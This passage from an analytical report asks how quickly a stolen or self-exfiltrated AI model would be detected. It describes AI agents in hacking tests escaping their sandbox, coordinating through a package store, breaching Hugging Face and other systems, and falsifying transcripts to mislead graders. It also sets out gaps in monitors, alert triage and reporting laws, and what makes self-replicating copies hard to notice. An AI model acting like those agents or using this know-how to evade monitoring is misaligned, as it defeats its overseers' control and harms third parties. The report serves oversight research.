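If the model is also on sale, even a correct match wouldn't show that a copy had been stolen, because the visitor might be a paying customer. But the developer and the cloud companies that also offer the model could check whether they had served any requests that fitted the visit. If none of them had, that would suggest that someone was running a copy elsewhere. The companies would need to share records quickly, which seems feasible, but no public case has tested this check.

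Some decoys try to get into the attacker's own machine, which would reveal a lot more. Pasquini and colleagues set this approach aside for general use because it can amount to hacking back. If the attacker is a rogue instance, the machine might also belong to an engineering firm that doesn't know it is hosting a model.

### Cloud companies, scanners, police and AI institutes

None of the remaining candidates has a public record of finding a rogue instance. What each could see follows from its ordinary work.

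Cloud companies know who rents each machine and how heavily the customer uses it, and their billing and abuse alerts could draw attention to a hijacked account. But many customers rent these machines to run large models, so a cloud company could see heavy use and have no reason to find it unusual. It would normally learn more from a complaint by the account's real owner, or from a victim who traced an attack to one of its IP addresses.

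Internet-scanning projects regularly contact very large numbers of public addresses and record which services respond. They could find a model server left open, or an exposed folder of the kind that revealed CrowdStrike's four groups. They can't inspect a machine that doesn't respond to unsolicited connections. A scan also can't easily show whether a copy is authorised, because an unauthorised copy of an open-weight model looks the same from outside as a hobbyist's.

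The police have powers that researchers lack, such as seizing a server or requiring a company to hand over its records. They usually start from a reported crime. In the 2025 espionage case, the developer informed the authorities, who had not raised the alarm themselves as far as the published account shows. Mandiant's summary groups all outsiders together, so it doesn't show how many of the 34% of cases came from the police and how many from security firms or business partners.

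Government AI institutes know more about the models and less about the internet. The staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which created *RepliBench*, would be well qualified to examine a suspicious server, but someone else would have to find it first, because testing models in a controlled setting doesn't show an institute what is running on other people's computers.

The people who can best observe a machine and the people who know what a rogue model looks like are mostly different people.

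### Would the developer notice that the weights had gone?

A developer's one chance to detect the problem before any outsider can is during the theft itself. Anthropic publishes a list of measures to protect its weights, and several would also help it notice an attempted theft. The most relevant is a limit on how fast data can leave the sensitive parts of its network. The weights of its models take up several terabytes, and a slower transfer gives the security team more time to notice it.

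Anthropic doesn't publish its limit on transfer speed, but a lower limit gives staff more time to notice a copy being made. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy, so the transfer could finish before the morning shift arrives. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes 18 and a half days, which gives staff two or three weekly reviews in which to spot it.

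Other measures make an attempt more conspicuous. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, so one stolen password should not be enough. People with special privileges have to log in again every hour. The cloud systems block attempts to write weights to storage outside the company's control. They also block sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the password is correct. A central system collects the logs and checks them for anomalies, and the security team could also investigate each blocked attempt.

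This is more than an outsider could learn about most companies' security, and there is presumably more, since Anthropic withheld some details for safety reasons. But the list shows only that an alarm exists, not how often it works or how quickly staff would notice a theft. It would help to know the median time that the company's own testers went undetected when they tried to copy a dummy file as large as the model's weights.

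Anthropic's protections are meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic says this goal excludes state programmes that target it specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. These are probably the thieves most likely to succeed and to keep quiet afterwards, though the measures might still catch some of them.

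If the model exfiltrated itself, different checks would apply. Anthropic uses Claude heavily for its own programming, and another copy of Claude reviews some of that work for signs of misbehaviour. As of February 2026, this supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Each time it ran, it also reviewed the agent's earlier actions in that session, so it covered more than 10% of actions in total.

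The supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks in the largest of four small tests, and 98% or more in the other three. These results are good but cover only the first step. In real use the supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model discarded those that looked like common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested the second model in the same way. A real attempt could therefore set off the first alarm and still be missed among thousands of false ones.

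As of February, neither the supervisors nor the staff had found anything in real use that would have contributed significantly to a model's escape or to the other dangers the company was looking for. The break-ins that Anthropic later found in its test records happened after that. They show that a developer can have a complete record of an agent's misconduct and not notice it until someone has a reason to search.

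### When the developer has to tell someone

A developer that discovers a theft may not have to report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority such as the police within 24 hours. But the law counts the exfiltration of weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Those two provisions would not apply if thieves quietly used a stolen model, or a copy ran unnoticed on a rented server, and nobody was hurt.

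The European Union's rules come closer to covering a quiet theft. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. The code counts the exfiltration of weights, by people or by the model itself, among serious cybersecurity breaches, for which a first report is due within five days of the developer learning of the breach.

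Early reports could make a rogue model easier to recognize. A cloud company or security firm that knew a particular model was missing could look for it, and someone could set up decoys with samples of its writing. But neither set of rules requires the developer to warn such firms directly, so these efforts would depend on what the authorities passed on. Because both deadlines start when the developer finds out, early reports can shorten the time between detection and recognition but not the time before detection.

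## How soon were the AI break-ins of 2026 noticed?

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company noticed within about two days. It took another week to establish that the agents were OpenAI's and that no human attacker was behind them. Anthropic found the oldest of its own four cases six to eight months after it happened. These incidents are the closest available substitute for a case involving a rogue instance, though none of the models was one.

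### What OpenAI saw before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network that could reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives a detailed chronology, with times in UTC.

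The trouble began in earlier training runs, when an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working separately. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the open internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

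The activity continued for another month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then the agents had held administrator rights over Artifactory for several hours, and they kept them for nine days.

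OpenAI intervened only after the agents put so much traffic through Artifactory that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

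A team had seen the message board in May, and responders had come across it again on 27 June. But at the time of the rebuild, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

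The people who let the run continue had some reason to do so. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so a port sweep was less surprising there than it would be on an ordinary company's server. Models also often cheat on tests, usually by looking up answers on public websites, and an agent that got online to find a missing file may have looked like another case of this. Without knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI received that spring and how many led to nothing serious, it is hard to tell whether this one stood out.

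### 54 days, 11 days or 12

On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. That was 54 days after the first unsanctioned internet access on 26 May and 11 days after agents regained access on 8 July. On 20 July, 12 days after the renewed access, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

The 54 days measure how long OpenAI took to grasp how serious the agents' internet access was. They are a poor measure of how long the agents went undetected, because a team had seen the access at about the time it began. By a strict definition, the time to detection was close to zero. Recognition was nearly as quick, at least within that team, since its members knew they were looking at an AI agent and that its internet access was not allowed.

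Starting the count on 8 July is also a problem, because it treats the rebuild as the end of one intrusion and the renewed access as the start of another. The research model behind most of the attack had been trained while agents had the earlier message board and internet access. OpenAI removed the agents' access but kept running models that had learned to look for it. When the board disappeared, agents running the research model made a new one by a different method within about two and a half days of the rebuild.

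Better monitoring could have shortened the lag considerably. OpenAI now runs a system that monitors the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. According to a news report reposted by fast-feed, OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first confirmed data theft, early on 11 July, the alert would have come by early on 10 July, a little over two days after agents regained internet access. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident. Like Anthropic's classifiers, this monitoring works only while the developer is running the model.

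### When Hugging Face noticed

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak of internal data to 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine that afternoon and had broad administrative access by the early hours of Sunday.

Hugging Face has not published the exact time it noticed the intrusion, but its public statements narrow it down. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access,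 so the team must have noticed before then.

If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face detected the intrusion between 43 and 58 hours after the first leak. If it began on Sunday, the gap could have been as short as 19 hours. The longer range seems more likely, because the disclosure describes agents moving between internal systems "over a weekend". The company's figure of "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers the whole stay and fits the upper end of that range.

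Two days is close to the median for the smaller firms that Sophos monitors all the time, and far below the 122 days for spies. Counting from 10 July, when OpenAI's agents found 14 valid access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, would add most of a day. One agent had used another exposed token as early as 13 May, two months before Hugging Face cut the attackers off. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in late May was connected with the July attack. Someone using a valid token looks much like its owner, so there may have been little for Hugging Face to notice in May.

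Some of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack, but accounts differ on why nobody acted sooner. According to noze's summary, nobody connected the signals from several tools in time. The security site breached.company writes that the tools did connect the signals but rated them too low. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the attack, reported for SANS, a security training organisation, that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face credits its discovery of the attack to an AI-assisted system that correlated the signals, so that system evidently did connect them, though late.

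The attack may have been noticed later because it fell on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this had not been true that weekend.

### How the two companies made the connection

By 16 July Hugging Face knew that the intruder was "an autonomous AI agent system". It had a record of more than 17,000 actions across many short-lived computing environments, taken partly from logs the agents had left on an outside machine. It did not know which model the agents used, but thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no safeguards. In either case, a human attacker would have chosen the target.

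OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. This agrees with OpenAI's account, in which the decisive alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July.

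Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off that alert. It wasn't directly related to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Some of these agents were running a different internal model and using keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its role if these later agents had stayed within their limits.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

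On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account where the agents kept their files and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they could compare it because both were already investigating. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

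Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July it found one more version still running with little traffic and shut it down. Nothing suggests that this version had escaped anyone's control. Even so, OpenAI had full access to its own machines and still took nine days from recognition to find every running version of the model.

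### Start dates that moved backwards

Early accounts of an incident tend to date its beginning too late. According to breached.company, the earliest reports described a single agent active for about two days. Forlini's timeline, published on 29 July, said OpenAI's models started the attack on 9 July, the best public date at the time. Four weeks later, OpenAI's technical report dated the first unsanctioned internet access to 26 May and the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, three months before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

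Even precise logs can leave some doubt about timing. Before reaching Hugging Face, agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Hugging Face's timeline has commands running there from 04:01 on 9 July, according to noze, but OpenAI puts the first one at 08:30. That difference of four and a half hours hardly matters if a break-in went unnoticed for weeks, but it matters more if the lag was only hours.

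METR and Redwood Research could check only part of this history. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. According to Wijk and colleagues, the researchers did not look into the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or how OpenAI conducted its investigation.

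Their work therefore supports the account of what the agents did from 8 to 13 July, but it can't confirm when OpenAI's staff first noticed anything. The dates of the May sighting and the June and July alerts come from OpenAI, which hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. The company has no obvious motive to invent warnings that it failed to act on, but it could have overlooked earlier ones.

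Even for the period they studied, the researchers were missing a small part of the agents' communication. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

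All four incidents that Anthropic found in its records happened in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

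The July search found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which was about to begin an independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has published only the months in which the January incident happened and was discovered, so it went unnoticed for between 182 and 242 days. McKerchar's account dates the earliest of the other three incidents to April. Anthropic's staff found it between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and Anthropic's own announcement on 30 July, so it went unnoticed for between 82 and 120 days. The remaining two happened no earlier than April, so they went unnoticed for at most 120 days.

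Nearly all of each long lag came after the agent had stopped, so these lags are not dwell times. Each run ended after 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the evidence then sat for months in an archive that nobody had reason to search. A rogue instance would still be active, and every extra day of activity would give someone another chance to notice it.

Such incidents can also be hard to find even with a complete record. After discovering the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts.

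Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor classified the incident as harmless based on its reasoning. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents, so a model may get past a monitor without trying to.

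The discoveries depended on one another. Hugging Face's disclosure put the company in touch with OpenAI, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its archive, and preparing for METR's investigation uncovered the January case. If Hugging Face had not disclosed, Anthropic would probably have taken longer to discover its cases.

### The lags side by side

An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. That is between 63 and 121 days after the breach, depending on the exact dates, though OpenAI may have known sooner.

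| Incident | First act | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed | Lag from first act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from the first unsanctioned internet access | 26 May | About 26 May | 20 July, as the source of the Hugging Face attack | An internal team, then a monitoring tool | 54 days to the alert that stopped the tests, 55 to recognition |
| OpenAI, from the renewed access | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July | A monitoring tool, then staff comparing evidence with Hugging Face | 11 days to the alert, 12 to recognition |
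| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | AI agent by 16 July, OpenAI's models on 20 July | Its own AI-assisted detection | About 2 days to detection, 9 to recognition |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | August | Staff collecting transcripts for METR | 182 to 242 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the other three | April | Late July | Late July | Staff searching old transcripts | 82 to 120 days |
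| Medicare portal | June | – | Government told in September | – | 63 to 121 days until the government was told |

The "first signal" column leaves out signals that nobody read. Anthropic had the transcripts of all four incidents from the day they happened, and Hugging Face's tools were producing alerts before anyone responded to them. The two OpenAI rows describe the same chain of events with different starting points, so they are not independent measurements.

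### Would a rogue instance go unnoticed for longer?

These were favourable cases because the developers could search their own logs. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had a reason to look, they found most of what they needed within days or weeks.

The agents at OpenAI were also very conspicuous. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and their traffic had already crashed Artifactory once. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions from the four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, about one every 22 seconds, and most of the actions failed. That is plenty of evidence for a detection system that correlates weak signals, yet Hugging Face still took about two days to notice the break-in. A single model working slowly would have left much less evidence.

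The agents also made little effort to hide from people, though they did try to deceive the program that they thought would score their work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making the record show a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that there was little evidence of agents trying to mislead human reviewers. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, the agents could falsify evidence when they saw a reason to, and a model that wanted to avoid shutdown would have a stronger reason.

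Other features of these incidents made them harder to notice than a rogue instance might be. They happened during hacking tests, where attacks are normal. OpenAI's on-call staff had an innocent explanation for the port sweep, and Anthropic's staff had reason to expect transcripts full of attempted break-ins. On an engineering firm's network, the same behaviour would have no such explanation, but it would be noticed only if someone was watching that network.

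The developers had also turned off safeguards that might have caught the agents. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, so the lags at the two companies were longer than they would be for a model misbehaving in ordinary commercial use. This difference doesn't apply to a rogue instance, which would also run without those safeguards.

Developers have also become more alert since July. Both companies have added monitoring, and a security team that sees an unexplained AI agent today has heard of the Hugging Face attack. Detection delays from the first half of 2026 may therefore overstate how long the same events would go unnoticed now. Greater alertness helps most where a developer is running the model, and less on machines that nobody checks.

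The Hugging Face lag is probably the most useful for estimating how soon a victim would notice, because the company could not see the agents' reasoning and did not know that a test was under way. It is still a single case, and conditions favored the defender, since Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted detection and the agents that attacked it were in a hurry.

How quickly the AI was recognised is a less reliable guide to how quickly a rogue instance would be. Hugging Face recognised that an AI agent was responsible within about three days of noticing the intrusion, mainly from the number and pattern of the actions. Establishing whose agent it was took until 20 July and required OpenAI's records. The developer of a rogue instance might have no credentials or server logs to match against the intrusion, unless it had already discovered the theft of the weights. The victim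 could know within a week that an AI had broken in, yet keep looking for a person behind it when there was none.

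## What does a model need to run, and what does that give away?

A rogue instance that never attacked anyone would still need a computer to run on, and the owner of that computer might notice it. A capable AI model takes up tens of gigabytes to more than a terabyte, while typical malware takes up a few megabytes at most. The model also runs at a useful speed only on GPUs, the expensive processors that do most AI computing. Its size and need for GPUs make it easier to notice than most intruders if someone is watching the machine, but nobody was watching in the main experiments on self-replicating models.

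### How large the weights are and how long they take to copy

The size of a model's file depends on how many parameters the model has (the learned numbers that make up its weights) and how many bits store each one. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each comes to 432 billion bits, or 54 gigabytes (GB). A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can copy it in 7.2 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte (TB) and would take 2.2 hours to copy over the same connection. On a line ten times slower, these copies would take 72 minutes and 22 hours.

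Using fewer bits per parameter shrinks the file and reduces the hardware needed to run the model, but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. vLLM's set-up guide *Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B* lists two GPUs for Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and one at 8 bits.

The largest open-weight models are far bigger. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model up to then according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 TB, but the cloud company Lambda puts the file at about 1.56 TB, presumably because some parts of the model use more bits. Lambda runs it on 16 GPUs in two linked servers, while an NVIDIA set-up guide specifies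 32 H200 GPUs.

In October, the French company Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs. Four B200s have less than 800 GB of memory in total, so this version must use fewer than 8 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | Copying time at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware |
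|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at 8 bits | 27 billion | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 1 GPU |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits | 27 billion | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 2 GPUs |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as used by Air and colleagues | 122 billion | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 H100 GPUs |
| Mistral Large 4, compressed | 1 trillion | Under 800 GB | Under 1.8 hours | 4 B200 or B300 GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 16 to 32 GPUs |

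Developers of closed models mostly don't publish their models' sizes, though Anthropic has given a rough figure of several terabytes. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list 13 models they tested, with sizes for the seven open ones but not the six closed ones. Elsewhere in the text, they put one of the closed models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, at more than a trillion parameters.

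A large transfer is conspicuous only while it lasts. Once a model is running, it mostly sends and receives text. At 50 tokens (fragments of words) per second and about four bytes per token, it writes about 17 megabytes a day, less than many people's email. Attacking other machines or stealing data would add to the traffic, but a copy that did neither would be hard to spot from the volume alone. Anyone who missed the transfer would have to notice the load on the machine instead.

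### What the machine's owner could notice

To produce each token, the computer has to read the parameters it is using from memory. For a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, that is 54 GB per token. An A100, an older data-centre GPU, can read about 2,000 GB per second, so it could produce at most about 37 tokens per second in a single conversation. An ordinary server processor reads a few hundred gigabytes per second, so it would produce only a few tokens per second. A model can run on a machine without a GPU, but it would get much less done each day.

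Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, and Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its 1 trillion. This greatly reduces the computing needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters. The weights normally take up GPU memory for as long as the model is loaded, even when it is idle.

An owner who uses the GPUs for other work would probably notice an exfiltrated model running on them quickly, because that work would slow down or fail for lack of memory. If the GPUs were otherwise idle, someone would have to check the monitoring data to see the extra load. Even then, the load wouldn't be suspicious in itself, because people buy GPUs to use them heavily.

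Electricity is a weaker clue. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, so two of them at full load use about 34 kilowatt-hours a day. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $5 a day, which few companies would notice. The 32 H200s in NVIDIA's guide for Kimi K3 would use about 540 kilowatt-hours a day, costing about $80, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. But anyone who owns that many GPUs probably has a large electricity bill already.

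Renting computers costs far more than the electricity they use. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour and of one A100 at $1 to $2. Over 30 days, the pair would cost $3,600 to $5,760 and the A100 $720 to $1,440. Sixteen GPUs for Kimi K3 would cost roughly $29,000 to $46,000 a month at the H100 price, but the actual cost is probably higher because the model tends to run on newer chips.

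The size of these clues therefore depends on who pays. If a rogue instance ran on a hijacked cloud account, the account's owner would face a large bill, and the cloud provider's alerts might go off sooner. If it ran on a hijacked server in a company's own building, the company would pay extra only for electricity. If the model or its human operators paid to rent servers, nobody would get an unexpected bill.

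### Tests of models that copy themselves

RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's 2025 set of replication tests, tested models on parts of replication separately. In one task, a model had to copy weights to another server despite protections such as encryption. In another, it had to install copies of itself across a network and have those copies do the same. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Air and colleagues identify this model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now long out of date.

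The institute simulated outside services where possible and left tests in realistic security environments for later. Some tasks had fixed protections, but the institute mentions no defenders looking for the model, so the results can't show how soon anyone would notice a copy. The institute designed RepliBench mainly to show when models were not yet dangerous. A model that failed some of the tasks probably couldn't replicate on its own, but one that passed them all might still fail to in the real world.

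By May 2026, AI models could break into a server, copy a model's weights onto it and start the model there in a single run, at least on easy targets. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested this on vulnerable servers and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

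These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 15%. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's 119 GB Qwen model instead of copying themselves. The improvement from 6% to 81% therefore measures how much better Claude became at breaking into an easy target and setting up a moderately sized model there. It doesn't show that Claude could steal its own weights or find enough GPUs to run them.

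The Qwen models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which needed only one A100, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). In a further test, the researchers gave this model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy breaking into the next machine. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. Such chains were unreliable, however. In a similar test with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, a copy produced another working copy on the next machine by itself in only 2 of 32 runs.

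Nobody was monitoring the machines in any of these runs, so the results can't show how soon anyone would notice a copy. Each machine had one fairly simple weakness, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues expect that in the real world, the hardest part would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

Palisade also built a public simulator of what might happen if such copies kept spreading. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, based on the results for Opus 4.6 and assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The researchers call this an upper limit. A population that grows by 81% every 45 minutes would reach about the same number, so the result follows almost entirely from the assumption that nothing slows the copies down.

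Such rapid growth would also be very hard to hide. If the 13,000 copies were of the 119 GB Qwen model, they would need about 26,000 H100s, and copying the weights would move 1.5 million gigabytes in half a day. A model that spread this fast might be difficult to stop, but people would probably notice it long before it reached 13,000 copies.

### A worm on a network nobody was guarding

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a longer-lasting form of replication in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is malware that spreads from one machine to another by itself. Older worms attack a few fixed weaknesses, so patching those weaknesses stops them. The researchers, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to look for a different way into each machine.

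The researchers ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. It installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and took about five days to reach half of them. Individual attacks often failed, and Clark, in *Import AI 467*, estimates that about 37% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The worm made up for this by trying again from several machines at once.

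The worm can spread to machines that are much too weak to run a model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. The others ran a small program that sent prompts over the network to a machine with a model and acted on the responses. The owner of an infected office computer or camera would therefore see only a new program and some unusual traffic, because the heavy load would be on the few machines running the model. Defenders could stop the worm from planning anything new by cutting off those machines, but they would have to cut off every infected machine with a GPU.

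To save on GPUs, the researchers had every copy of the worm in the main experiment use a shared GPU pool that they had set up, so the experiment didn't test whether the worm could set up its own model on a new machine. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). A real worm that began with a single GPU might therefore spread more slowly than the one in the main experiment.

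The network had no antivirus software, endpoint monitoring or active firewall. Every machine had at least one weakness, and any machine could reach any other. The researchers also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, to keep criminals from using their work. The worm therefore left consistent traces, including unusual network connections, new login keys and repeated use of the same stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues say security tools could look for these traces, but a future attacker could use the same kind of model to avoid leaving them.

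The worm's speed matters more for detection than the number of machines it reached. It was slow because the model needed hundreds of rounds of inference for each target. Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would. At its roughly steady early rate, the worm would have reached about seven machines in two days, the median dwell time among the customers that Sophos monitors constantly. The median in Mandiant's cases, 14 days, would have given it twice as long as the experiment did. But a worm attacking every machine it can reach would probably set off more alarms than the human intruders in those cases.

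### Would the traffic and the load stand out?

Moving a model of hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, according to security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* who had no part in Palisade's research. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thinks that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself for now because it would need too many resources.

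This argument is strongest for the largest models. A copy of Kimi K3 would take at least an hour to transfer, even at three gigabits per second, and would then occupy 16 or more GPUs. Few organisations have that many in one place, and those that do have paid a great deal for them and probably keep track of who uses them.

Air and colleagues agree that a copy would produce visible signs, such as large transfers, unusual GPU use and new inference software, but they doubt that these would be enough to detect it. In their experiments, the agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for. Sometimes an agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, as any developer might. Large model files and inference servers are also routine at companies that work with AI.

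The machines best suited to running a model may therefore be the ones where it looks most normal. A sudden 54 GB transfer and a fully loaded GPU might seem odd on the engineering firm's server from the earlier example, unless the firm runs simulations on it. The same activity might go unnoticed in a university's AI laboratory, where dozens of students download models and leave them running. But the students would also be competing for the GPUs, and one of them might well ask whose job was using the memory.

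Air and colleagues also compare the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took with the median of 10 days that Mandiant reported for detecting intruders in 2023. The comparison, which suggests that copies could multiply long before anyone responded, is somewhat misleading because the 10 days describe people who broke into a network, many of whom were trying to stay quiet. Each new copy of a model requires another large transfer and puts another machine under load, so a model that kept replicating would give defenders many more chances to notice it.

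Another reply to the practitioners is that a rogue instance doesn't have to be very large. The worm's model fits on a single A100, according to Clark. Small models are also improving without getting bigger. Air and colleagues tested two generations of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of GPU. The older one took full control of the target in 36% of its runs and never produced a working copy. The newer one took control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. The samples are small, at 25 and 31 runs, but the difference in the rate of control is large.

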